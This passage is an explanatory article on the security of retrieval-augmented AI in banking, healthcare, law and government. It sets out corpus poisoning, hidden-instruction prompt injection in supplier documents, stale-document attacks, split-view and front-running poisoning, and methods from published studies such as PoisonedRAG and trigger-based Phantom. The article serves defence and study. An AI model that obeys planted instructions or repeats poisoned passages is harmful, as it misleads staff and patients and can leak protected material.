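# Retrieval-Augmented AI in Finance, Healthcare, Law and Government: Security and the Integrity of Retrieved Data

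## How retrieval-augmented systems work and why their answers depend on their sources

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way to build systems that answer questions in ordinary language. One component fetches passages relevant to the question from a collection of documents, called the retrieval corpus. A language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it) then writes the answer from those passages. On its own, a language model can use only what was in its training data, so it has no access to an organisation's private papers and its information goes out of date when a rule changes. With retrieval, the organisation can update the corpus without changing the model.

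Retrieval-augmented systems suit banks, hospitals, law practices and public agencies because these organizations work from large bodies of documents that change often. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lawyers, engineers and finance analysts at Ontario Power Generation, a regulated Canadian electricity producer, use to search thousands of pages of regulatory filings. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* (Jamil, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) describes one that answers medical questions in Turkish inside a diabetes-care app, where a clinician reviews each answer before the patient receives it. In both systems the model words the answer using facts from the documents. The answers therefore depend on the integrity of the corpus, meaning that each document is what its accountable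 source issued, unaltered and still in force.

### From document to answer

Suppose an employee asks their bank's internal assistant how large a payment can be before it needs a second approver. The bank's payments policy sets the limit at £10,000. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* divides the process of getting from document to answer into seven stages, and this example can illustrate the main ones.

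The process starts with ingestion, long before anyone asks a question. The bank gathers its policies, procedures, contracts and manuals, converts them to plain text and records each one's title, date and author. Most systems also filter documents at this stage. Jamil and colleagues removed duplicates and any hospital article shorter than 200 characters, which left 22,135 articles, but neither step tests whether an article is true.

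Next the system splits each document into passages, because a model works better with a few relevant paragraphs than with whole manuals. Jamil and colleagues split their articles into 206,166 passages of 1,000 characters, each overlapping its neighbour by 150. De Costa and colleagues used passages of 500 to 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This step can lose the answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test pipeline that discards fragments of fewer than 20 tokens and records whether the correct answer survives. Discarding short fragments could remove a payment limit in the last line of a document before any search takes place.

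A second, smaller model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more that represents its meaning. Texts about the same thing get similar lists. When the employee's question arrives, the system embeds it too and compares it with every passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, divided by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. A score near 1 means the texts are close in meaning. Many systems add a score for shared keywords or use another model to reorder the best candidates.

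Similarity scores measure subject matter, so a passage that gives a limit as £10,000 scores almost the same as one that gives it as £50,000 in nearly the same words.

The system keeps only the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k. With k = 5 and 100,000 passages in the bank's index, the other 99,995 have no influence on the answer. These five passages go into a prompt, the text that the model receives. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an example with k = 5, in which the prompt contains an instruction to answer from the context, then the passages, then the question. The model writes its reply from this prompt, usually with a citation for each claim, such as "£10,000 (Payments Policy, section 4)".

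### Three false passages in 100,000

Suppose three passages in the bank's index give the limit as £50,000 and resemble the question closely enough to rank in the top five. They make up 0.003% of the corpus but 60% of the five passages the model receives.

A larger corpus offers no protection. If the bank indexed another 9.9 million passages about mortgages and pensions, the share of false passages would fall to 0.00003%, but the model would still read the same three passages. An attacker only has to outrank the few genuine passages on that subject, and experiments on test collections confirm that a few planted texts can be enough to change the answer.

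A majority matters because language models tend to favour whatever the prompt repeats. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly downloadable models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, and attributed each fact to a source. When each version appeared once, most models favoured a government agency or a newspaper over a private individual or a social media account. When the social media version appeared twice and the government version once, every model switched to the social media version. Repeating a version shifted the models' preference by about 30 percentage points on average even when both copies came from the same account, whereas attributing a single copy to two accounts shifted it by only about 6 points. The tests used multiple-choice questions and no step-by-step reasoning, so the size of the effect in a working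 assistant may differ. Still, the bank cannot assume that one passage from its payments policy will prevail over three from elsewhere just because the policy is more official.

The number of false passages an attacker needs for a majority depends on k, the number retrieved. The first version of the Ontario system gave the model 15,000 to 25,000 tokens per question, or between 19 and 50 passages at the sizes it used, so three false passages would be a minority. At k = 30, an attacker would need 16 for a majority, or 0.016% of the bank's corpus. In a later version, the model runs several searches of about five passages each and rewords its query between them, which gives both genuine and false passages more chances to appear.

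### Integrity and confidentiality

Security specialists treat integrity and confidentiality as separate properties. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 135 works and applied this distinction to RAG. An attack on integrity makes the system produce, retrieve or act on content the attacker chose. An attack on confidentiality infers or extracts protected material, for instance by finding out whether a particular patient's record is in a hospital's corpus. Such a leak can occur even if every document in the corpus is accurate. Leaks are relevant to the trustworthiness of sources only when a corrupted source causes them, as when a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to add other clients' account details to the answer.

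Research on attacks concentrates on the corpus. Xu and colleagues counted 64 works mainly about attacks, and in 42 of them the attacker acts first on the stored documents. They also counted 56 works mainly about defences, and in four of them the defence acts there. An attacker who plants a document in the corpus doesn't need to touch the model or the user's question, and the document stays in place for everyone who asks afterwards.

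### Four ways a corpus loses integrity

Suppose someone adds a file called "Payment approvals: quick guide" to a bank's shared drive, and it falsely gives the limit as £50,000. The genuine policy is still there and still correct. This is the simplest form of corpus poisoning, which means adding or altering documents so that the system gives the answers an attacker wants. One file can yield several passages, so it can supply a majority of those the system retrieves.

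*Someone alters a genuine document in place.* An insider changes a figure in section 4 of the bank's payments policy. The title, author and location are still correct, so a reader who follows the citation finds the bank's own policy with the wrong figure in it. The same thing can happen by accident, as when a scanner misreads £10,000 as £70,000. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark for damaged document collections, includes wrong digits as one of its four types of corruption because typing errors and misread scans are a common source of error in tables and scanned documents.

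*Someone plants hidden instructions.* A supplier's contract might include a line in white type telling the model to answer, when asked about approval limits, that none apply. The contract need not contain any false statement about payments. If the model follows the instruction, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. The *prompt injection* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms traces the weakness to joining untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. RAG does this with every question, since the retrieved passages and the bank's own instructions reach the model as one text.

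*A document can stay in the index after it goes out of force.* The bank's 2023 policy, which set the limit at £25,000, is still there. The file is genuine and unaltered, and it was once correct. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a policy was amended from 30 days to 60. Both versions are almost equally similar to the question, so ranking by similarity cannot distinguish the current version from the old one.

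The newer document often ranks far lower. Bacellar (2026) points out in *Controlling Authority Retrieval* that a system that ranks by similarity alone and passes the top k documents to the model will leave out the one now in force if k or more others score above it. In one example, a security engineer asks whether a flaw in a software package is still unpatched. The notice that disclosed the flaw matches the question almost word for word, but the release note for the fix uses different vocabulary and ranks 420th of 2,300 documents. In Bacellar's tests on three collections, similarity search led to the right answer without overlooking the replacement document for 27% of questions on security advisories, 17% on overruled US Supreme Court decisions and 6% on drug records. Adding a second search, for later documents about the same package, case or drug, raised these figures to 98%, 93% and 77%.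 The bank has the same problem if the new limit arrived in a circular headed "Changes to delegated authority" that does not contain the words "second approver".

An outdated passage often overrides a model's correct answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. It counted a failure only when a model answered correctly unaided and then incorrectly after receiving the old document. Without an instruction to trust the document, this happened to 30% of answers from Meta's Llama and 37% from Alibaba's Qwen. With an instruction to follow it, the rates were 66% and 75%. The second condition is close to normal practice, since RAG prompts commonly tell the model to rely on the retrieved passages, and the prompt of Jamil and colleagues restricts it to them. Stronger models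 can fail too, and in a smaller test, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had got right.

Dates on the documents helped little. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document unchanged and varied only the date on which the model had to answer, and the models barely adjusted. When the prompt also stated when the guidance ceased to apply, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and the larger Llama in at least 47, though smaller models improved less. For the bank, "issued March 2023" is therefore a much weaker safeguard than "in force until 30 June 2025". The bank is also more exposed than these tests suggest, because the tested models had learned the correct answer in training. The bank's internal limit is in no public model's training data, so only another passage can contradict the outdated figure.

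### Who can write to the corpus

A document enters the corpus when someone with access puts it there, or when an automatic process collects it. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of security risks from a non-profit foundation for software security, names insiders, prompts, the initial loading of data and unverified data providers as origins of poisoned material, and notes that the poisoning can be unintentional. For an organisation like the bank, the people who can write include:

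- staff, who save files to shared drives, edit internal web pages and forget to delete old drafts;
- suppliers, whose contracts, invoices and product manuals the bank indexes, along with any data feeds it buys;
- customers, whose emails, complaint forms and attachments end up in case files;
- anyone at all with a web page, if the system crawls the web.

Even people in the outermost group can affect an assistant's sources. The medical corpus of Jamil and colleagues came from a public dataset of articles that others had gathered from the websites of 14 Turkish hospitals and healthcare providers. Anyone who could edit one of those sites before the articles were collected could, in effect, edit the assistant's sources. The bank depends on its documents much as a software company depends on the outside code it builds on. Many of the people on this list, however, don't know that an assistant uses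 their files, and they write for other readers.

### Why accountability makes sources matter

In regulated work, someone is responsible for the advice. If the assistant replies "£50,000" and a fraudulent payment of £40,000 leaves the bank on one signature, the employee who released it, the manager who owns the control and the bank itself are responsible, even though they may not have seen the three false passages. A clinician who approves a drafted reply, or a utility that gives its regulator a figure, likewise vouches for documents that a ranking formula selected.

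They may also have to show later how the answer came about, which requires the question, the prompt, the model version and the exact passages as they stood on the day. The first version of the Ontario system always returned the same passages for the same query, as long as the corpus stayed the same. In the latest version, the model plans its own research and gives parts of it to subordinate agents, which read at length and return only a summary. This works better for hard questions, but more has to be recorded, because the summary alone does not show which passages it was based on. Altering a document in place damages the record as well as the answer. If someone corrects the policy without recording the change and the bank then reruns the employee's question, the answer will be £10,000, which does not explain the payment. Jamil and colleagues log the queries, the retrieved passages and the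 responses, which is roughly the minimum needed to reconstruct an answer.

Citations generally help users, but they may also lead them to accept wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an assistant that cited its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistant was right on 92.9% of the questions where physicians judged that a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others, so trusting a supported answer was reasonable. When the assistant was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the assistant's, but gave it up in 15 of 23 cases where one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged which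 citations were supportive, so the study shows an association but cannot prove that the citations changed their minds. No one had tampered with the sources in this study, but a planted passage would give a wrong answer the same kind of support that preceded most of these reversals.

Other readers seldom check the source. In the experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants trusted answers with citations more, but they checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested 4,927 US adults and found that reference links raised trust as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. People do pay some attention to quality, since random citations earned less trust than relevant ones in the first study. These participants were members of the public with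 little at stake, and a compliance officer may well be more careful.

However, care is less effective when the source is wrong. Automatic checks commonly compare the answer with the retrieved passages. The Turkish system scored 0.91 out of 1 on one such measure, called faithfulness, but an answer of £50,000 drawn from three false passages would also score well. A physician can compare the citation with what they learned in years of training, but the bank employee asked the assistant because they did not know the limit, and the cited document will also give it as £50,000.

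## The comparison between a retrieval corpus and a software supply chain

Most commercial software contains code that its seller did not write, so software companies have built tools that record where outside code came from and detect whether anyone has changed it. A bank could use the same methods for its documents if a retrieval corpus resembles a software supply chain closely enough. The two are similar when the problem is tampering with documents on their way into the corpus, but much less so when the problem is whether a document is true or still in force.

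### How software reaches its users

A software supply chain is everything that goes into a program before it runs on a customer's computer. Developers download ready-made components, called packages, from online libraries called registries. These packages, and any other packages they need, are the program's dependencies. A process called a build then turns the dependencies and the developers' own code into a finished program. The company usually signs the program digitally with a secret key, so that customers can check who issued it and that no one has altered it since. Later versions arrive as updates.

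Anyone who corrupts one of these stages can reach every customer further along. The best-known case is the attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks, including those of US government agencies. The US Government Accountability Office's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers first inserted test code into Orion and then, from February 2020, a backdoor, a hidden program that gives an intruder remote access. Nearly 18,000 customers received an update containing the backdoor. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that the attackers broke into fewer than 100 of them.

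The attackers left SolarWinds' stored source code untouched, so a developer who reread it would have found nothing wrong. The company found that they had planted a program in the build environment, which inserted the backdoor only while a build was running. The security news site Krebs on Security (2021) reported that SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out through its normal updates, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. An outside security firm, FireEye, discovered the backdoor after detecting an intruder in its own systems in November 2020.

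### Matching the parts

SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software supply chains, sorts known attacks by the stage at which they happened. Several of these attacks have a close equivalent at the bank whose payments policy sets a £10,000 limit.

| Software | Retrieval corpus | What went wrong in software | What could go wrong at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a package | Source of a document | A contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added code that redirected funds to themself | An insider changes the limit in the payments policy |
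| Registry | Shared drive, crawled website or data feed | An attacker uploaded a malicious package with a name close to that of Browserify, a popular tool | Someone saves a false "quick guide" beside the genuine policy |
| Build | Ingestion | Attackers inserted a backdoor into Orion during the build | A faulty or compromised conversion program changes the figure on its way into the index |
| Dependency list | Corpus inventory | A company without a list cannot tell whether a newly reported flaw affects it | No one knows which assistants still use the 2023 policy |
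| Update | Re-crawl | An attacker released a malicious new version of event-stream, a package that other programs already used | A supplier's web page changes after the bank has approved it |

The closest parallel is between building software and ingesting documents. If someone compromised the bank's conversion program, the policy library would hold the correct file but the index would hold the wrong text, just as SolarWinds had clean source code and a corrupted product. SolarWinds responded by running its builds in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and comparing the results. The bank could similarly convert each policy with two unrelated programs and compare the text. This might also catch scanning errors, such as one program misreading £10,000 as £70,000.

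The comparison is weakest where the system selects what to use. A developer requests a package by name, so a malicious package with a similar name harms only those who pick it by mistake. Once ingested into a corpus, a false quick guide can be retrieved for any question on its subject. SLSA does not directly address how packages are chosen, so it helps least with selection, where a corpus is most exposed.

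### What software security built in response

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of the components in a program. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, issued in July 2026 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, lists the information an SBOM should contain, including each component's producer, name, version, identifiers, licence and dependencies. When someone reports a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs to find out whether it is affected. CISA also asks SBOM authors to state when a value is unknown or withheld, and to produce a new SBOM for each new version of the software.

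A software bill of materials may leave out files that are not code, so the inventory for a bank's assistant could be complete without listing a single policy. The G7 (2026) guidance on bills of materials for AI is a better fit because it covers datasets. *AIBOM Fields Explained*, a guide to it by the software firm Redwerk, lists ten dataset fields, including provenance (where the data came from), sensitivity and licence, but none for the date on which the data stops applying.

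Developers can also use hash pinning. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and no one has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. A developer records the hash of the approved package version, and the installation program rejects any file that does not match, so the build stops if an attacker later replaces the package.

A hash shows that a file has not changed since someone approved it, but not how the file was made. SLSA's *Build* levels grade the evidence on that point:

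- At Level 1, the build produces a record of its inputs and process, which helps to catch mistakes but is easy to forge.
- At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build.
- At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that users control. This protects against tampering during the build, which is how the attackers corrupted Orion.

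in-toto, a related open-source project, supplies a common format for attestations, which are signed statements that others can verify. In in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement identifies its subject by hash, names the type of claim and then gives the claim itself, for example that the file came from a particular build service. The matching depends only on the hash, whatever kind of file it is, and the project accepts proposals for new types of claim. The bank could therefore use the same format to state that a PDF with a given hash is its payments policy and has been in force since 1 July 2025.

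Vendors have not yet extended these tools to the documents behind AI assistants. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the products of four vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google. Their retrieval services can return links to sources, but none provides cryptographic provenance for the corpus. The model writes the citations, and nothing binds them to the documents in a way that would reveal tampering. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) reports the same gap for stored embeddings and proposes signing them. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that draws up bills of materials for AI systems in operation, including their RAG components, and marks which details it inferred and which it could not resolve.

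### An inventory entry for one bank policy

An equivalent for documents would need most of the fields in an SBOM, along with some that software rarely requires. An entry for the bank's payments policy might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title and version | Payments Policy, version 5 |
| Issuer | Payments Risk department |
| Approval | Head of Payments Risk, 12 June 2025, signature attached |
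| Hash of the file | SHA-256: 9f2c…41ab |
| Hash of the extracted text | SHA-256: 03d7…e8c5 |
| In force from | 1 July 2025 |
| In force until | No end date set; last checked 1 December 2026 |
| Replaces | Version 4, in force until 30 June 2025 |
| Amended by | Unknown; no one has checked the circulars issued since approval |
| Applies to | UK branches; not the Frankfurt subsidiary |
| Collected from | Internal policy library |
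| Added to the index | 9 July 2025; 38 passages; conversion program version 2.3 |

The first hash reveals a change to the policy file, and the second reveals a change to the text after conversion. Each passage would need a link back to this entry. The system could then remove passages that are not in force before the model receives them, or add the end date to the prompt. Adding the end date helped the larger models in the study by Ahmed and colleagues disregard old guidance.

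The "Amended by" field is the hardest to fill. A software producer normally gives a changed package a new version number, but a circular headed "Changes to delegated authority" can change the payment limit without altering the policy file, so the file's hash would still match. An entry of "unknown" at least shows the reviewer where to look.

### Split-view and front-running poisoning

An attacker can exploit the time between a text's approval and its collection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that do this. The paper studied training data, not retrieval data, and some dataset maintainers have since changed their practice.

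In split-view poisoning, the person who checks a web page and the person who later downloads it receive different content. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini and colleagues found that some of the listed domain names had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve new images. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied. The team bought several of these domains, served no images and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned.

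In front-running poisoning, an attacker makes a short-lived edit just before someone copies the data. English Wikipedia publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month. The copying program works through them in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but about 32% of reversions take more than an hour. An edit that is live when the program copies the article stays in the published copy after editors remove it from the site. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep real figures lower.

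They also searched two image datasets for signs that anyone had bought domains to plant images, and found none.

Much of this applies to a corpus that the bank refreshes from the web. Suppose its staff approve a supplier's product page in January and the system collects the page again every Sunday. If the supplier goes out of business and its domain name expires, whoever buys it can write anything on a page that the bank has already approved. Front-running is also possible, because a website's owner can see the crawler's weekly visits in the server's logs, as the researchers did with downloads, and change the page just before the next visit. Unlike false text in a published copy of Wikipedia, the false page would be replaced at the next crawl, but the assistant would use it for a week.

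The defences need more adaptation. For split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a hash with each address so that users could discard anything that had changed, and six of the ten datasets adopted this. But harmless changes also break the match. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. The bank re-crawls pages to pick up changes, so it cannot discard every page that has changed. It could hold those pages for review, but most of the changes would probably be harmless.

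To counter front-running, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying the release of each copy so editors can correct it first. Extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that Wikipedia's editors catch from 50% to 90%. A supplier's website has no such editors, and waiting would also delay genuine corrections.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) later studied an approach that doesn't require buying a domain, which is to plant text in the public comments under web pages. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and replaced the comments in stored copies with their own text. Of these planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the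 filters that developers use to clean training data. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13% of all pages. A bank that only removes duplicates and very short pages would probably filter out much less of the planted text, although it would also crawl far fewer sites. The researchers also found that advertisements did not work, because their text does not appear in what a crawler extracts.

That experiment was a simulation, but planted text already appears on the live web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 9,676 Common Crawl pages containing prompt injections. Many had been there for a long time, so a fresh crawl would often collect them again. The injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more frequent on sites outside the top 100,000, where a bank's smaller suppliers are likely to be. These findings do not show that anyone has targeted a particular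 organisation's corpus.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A signature shows who issued a file and that the file has not changed since, but not that its contents are true. In *Beyond the Document*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) built signed packages that combine a professional report with its evidence and a list of hashes. They recomputed the hashes and found that they matched, but pointed out that a match does not establish that the facts are accurate, or even that the named approver approved them. If the head of Payments Risk signs a policy with a typing error in section 4, every check will still pass.

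Retrieved text is harder to test than software. A developer can run a package in isolation, test what it does and scan it for known flaws, but only a reader who knows the right payment limit can spot a false one. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) asked three volunteers with experience of editing Wikipedia to judge 150 false passages, 50 from each of three attack methods. The volunteers thought that 78% of the passages from the study's own method would survive a first review, compared with 34% and 12% for two older methods. The study was small and measured only how plausible the passages looked. The bank is better placed than Wikipedia because the policy's owner knows the right limit, although there may be no one who knows whether a supplier's manual is correct. Software testing also has limits, as the SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for months.

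*A document's authority depends on when and where someone relies on it.* A program is usually the same everywhere and its newest version replaces the last, whereas the correct payment limit depends on the date and the branch. If an auditor asks about a payment made in May 2025, the right limit is £25,000, which appears only in the old policy, so the bank cannot simply delete that policy. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) argues that a legal answer is correct only if it rests on the rule in force on a particular date, at its place in the hierarchy of rules and by virtue of a recognised official act. Similarity scores don't contain the rule's dates, its rank or the act that gave it force.

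de Martim therefore argues that a system needs to store both the time when a rule has effect and the time when someone recorded it. In the sample entry, the new policy took effect on 1 July 2025 but entered the index on 9 July. An employee who asked on 3 July would have received the old limit, and only the two dates together explain why.

Amendments make this harder, since an amending law usually gives only the new wording of the parts it changes. Someone must combine it with the original to get the current rule. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models combined the texts exactly for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. A later rule can also end an earlier one without mentioning it. De Martim recommends that software flag such cases for a lawyer instead of deciding them.

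*A genuine document may no longer be in force.* The 2023 policy would still have a valid signature and a matching hash. Software has a partial equivalent in security advisories, which warn about a package after its release. Companies compare these advisories with their SBOMs. The bank would similarly need a withdrawal notice that names the old policy and updates its entry.

### What signing is still worth

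One reply to these objections is that signing does not prove software safe either. SLSA states that it does not assess code quality or deal with producers who intentionally write malicious programs, and *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* warns against treating an attestation or a bill of materials as proof that a system is safe. Software companies still use these measures because they reduce the number of people who can attack and help trace those who do.

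The SolarWinds attack shows that supply-chain controls make attacks harder but don't stop every attacker. An impostor can upload a package to a public registry in minutes, but the SolarWinds attackers had to get inside the company to issue a backdoor under its signature. SolarWinds found that they had access for at least nine months before their first test. Few attackers have the resources for this. Weaker measures also deter people with something to lose, such as SLSA's example of an employee who could be fired.

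At the bank, anyone who can save a file to the shared drive can currently plant the quick guide. If the index accepted only policies signed by the responsible department, that person would need to steal a signing key or persuade someone to approve a false document. If they succeeded, the signature would show whose key to investigate. Researchers have built prototypes of such checks for RAG systems.

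Signing works best against planted files and altered policies, because the bank controls who may issue a policy. It does little about a supplier who hides an instruction in a contract, since the supplier's signature would be genuine, but the bank would know whom to hold responsible. The bank can't require signatures on most customer emails and public web pages, but it could record where the text came from and keep the assistant from using it to answer questions about policy.

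## Experiments that plant false documents in general test collections

A false file that gets past ingestion may still have no effect, because the system may never retrieve it or the model may base its answer on a genuine one instead. Since 2024, researchers have measured how often planted files succeed, mostly by adding false texts to large public collections and counting how many questions the system then answers as they intended.

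### The common design

The experiments use public question sets that come with collections of texts. Natural Questions has about 2.7 million texts and HotpotQA has 5.2 million, all from Wikipedia. MS MARCO has 8.8 million texts from web pages. HotpotQA questions often require facts from more than one text.

The researchers usually pick 100 questions from each set and choose a false answer to each one. They write one or more texts that support each false answer, add them to the collection and ask the system the questions. The system typically gives the model the five top-ranked texts. The attack success rate is the share of questions for which the system gives the chosen false answer.

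Later studies largely copied the design of the experiment in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). A program counted an attack as successful whenever the reply contained the words of the false answer, which slightly overstated the success rate. When the researchers read GPT-4's replies to Natural Questions themselves, they counted 92% as successes, compared with the program's 97%. In one reply, GPT-4 credited the false composer of a musical only "in an alternate universe", a phrase from the planted text, and then named the real one.

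### Retrieved and believed

A planted text has to meet two conditions. The system must retrieve it, and the model must then give its answer instead of the genuine one. For a single planted text, the chance of success is therefore:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(believed, given retrieved)

An attack fails if the system almost never retrieves the planted text, or if the model almost never gives the planted answer after the text is retrieved. When Zou and colleagues planted only copies of the question, the system retrieved them every time, but the attack succeeded on just 3% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset because the copies contained no answer. They also planted strings of characters that a program had tuned to make a model give the false answer. The system retrieved none of these, and the success rate was 2%.

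The method that met both conditions joined a copy of the question, which made the text rank highly, to a false passage of about 30 words written by GPT-4. The researchers kept the passage if a model given only that passage produced the false answer, and otherwise asked GPT-4 for another. Each text took about two attempts, and the method required no access to the collection, the retriever or the model under attack.

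In the Natural Questions tests, the system retrieved 96% of the planted texts. When exactly one of the five texts the model read was false, the model gave the false answer 48% of the time. A single planted text should therefore succeed on about 46% of questions (0.96 × 0.48), but this is an estimate because the 96% comes from tests with five planted texts per question.

The second factor rises quickly as more of the five texts are false:

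| False texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The third row covers the bank with three false passages in its top five. A majority of false texts helps the attacker but is not necessary, since two false texts out of five still changed the answers to about two-thirds of the questions or more.

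The same figures show why five planted texts work so well. The system retrieved 4.8 of them on average. If it retrieved all five for 80% of questions and four for the other 20%, the success rate would be 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 90% = 98%, close to the 97% that Zou and colleagues measured.

### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues tested the attack with five planted texts per question on eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and versions of Meta's Llama 2. Across these models, its success rate ranged from 88% to 97% on Natural Questions, from 93% to 99% on HotpotQA and from 89% to 96% on MS MARCO. Before the attack, the default system, which used PaLM 2, had answered between 70% and 83% of the questions correctly.

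The size of the collection made little difference. The researchers repeated the test on a copy of English Wikipedia split into 21 million texts, where five texts are about 0.00002% of the total, and success rates were between 94% and 100%.

Giving the model more texts to read helped more, because it added genuine ones. But with 50 texts per question, about five of them false, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. The first version of the Ontario system, which read up to 50 passages per question, would therefore have been only partly protected.

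More elaborate systems also did somewhat better. Two designs that check whether retrieved texts are relevant reduced the attack's success rate to between 73% and 87%. Planted texts are written to be relevant, so this check cannot remove them. An agent that planned its own searches gave the false answer to 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS MARCO.

Across 1,000 other questions, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3%, and none of its answers changed. If the bank checked its assistant every month with a fixed list of questions, it would probably notice nothing unless the list included the question about payment limits.

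### A trigger word instead of a known question

An attacker who cannot predict the question can target a word in it instead. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) built a planted text that the system retrieves only when the question contains a chosen trigger, such as a person's or a company's name, whatever the rest of the question is about.

Simply repeating the trigger in the text did not work, because the system never ranked the text among the top results. The researchers instead took a set of unrelated questions and made a second copy of each with the trigger added. A program then replaced the words of the planted text one at a time to reduce this quantity, averaged over all the questions:

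similarity(text, question) − similarity(text, question with trigger)

Suppose the text scores 0.2 against "When does the contract end?" and 0.8 against the same question with a supplier's name added. The first score minus the second is −0.6, so the system will tend not to retrieve the text unless the question names the supplier.

A second part of the text is a command, and a third part, tuned in a similar way, makes the model more likely to obey it. Depending on the command, the model refused to answer, gave a hostile opinion of the named person or brand, insulted the user or disclosed the other passages it had retrieved. A supplier could use this to make the bank's assistant say "I don't know" whenever an employee asks about a competitor. Phantom is a form of indirect prompt injection, unlike PoisonedRAG, which relies only on false statements.

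This flexibility requires the attacker to know more, because the program that tunes the text needs the internal parameters of a retriever and a language model. Attackers can often get these, since many organisations use models that anyone can download. Chaudhari and colleagues also found that texts tuned on open models worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose parameters are secret. They then attacked Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA product that answers questions from the files on a user's computer. Without knowing how it was built, they made it give biased opinions and disclose passages.

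Attacks that do not depend on a known question are now common in research. Among the 64 attack papers in their survey, Xu and colleagues counted 31 whose attacks target unknown future questions or try to extract whatever the corpus contains.

### One document per question

An attacker may not be able to plant five texts per question without someone noticing. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who can plant only one. The model may see the genuine answer in several other texts and may also have learned it in training, so their method writes a passage that connects every element of the question and adds an invented, recently dated endorsement from a suitable institution. Across six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, its average success rate was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions.

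*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also limits the attacker to one text per question. Its method, CorruptRAG, presents the genuine answer as out of date.

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared these methods on newer models and added one of their own. Its planted text names the genuine answer, calls it a common mistake and explains how the mistake arose. They ran five attacks against eight models with 100 questions from each set, and kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The table gives average success rates over the three sets.

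| What the planted text does | Four cheaper models | Four frontier models | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the false answer (PoisonedRAG, one text) | 54.7% | 42.8% | 40.7% |
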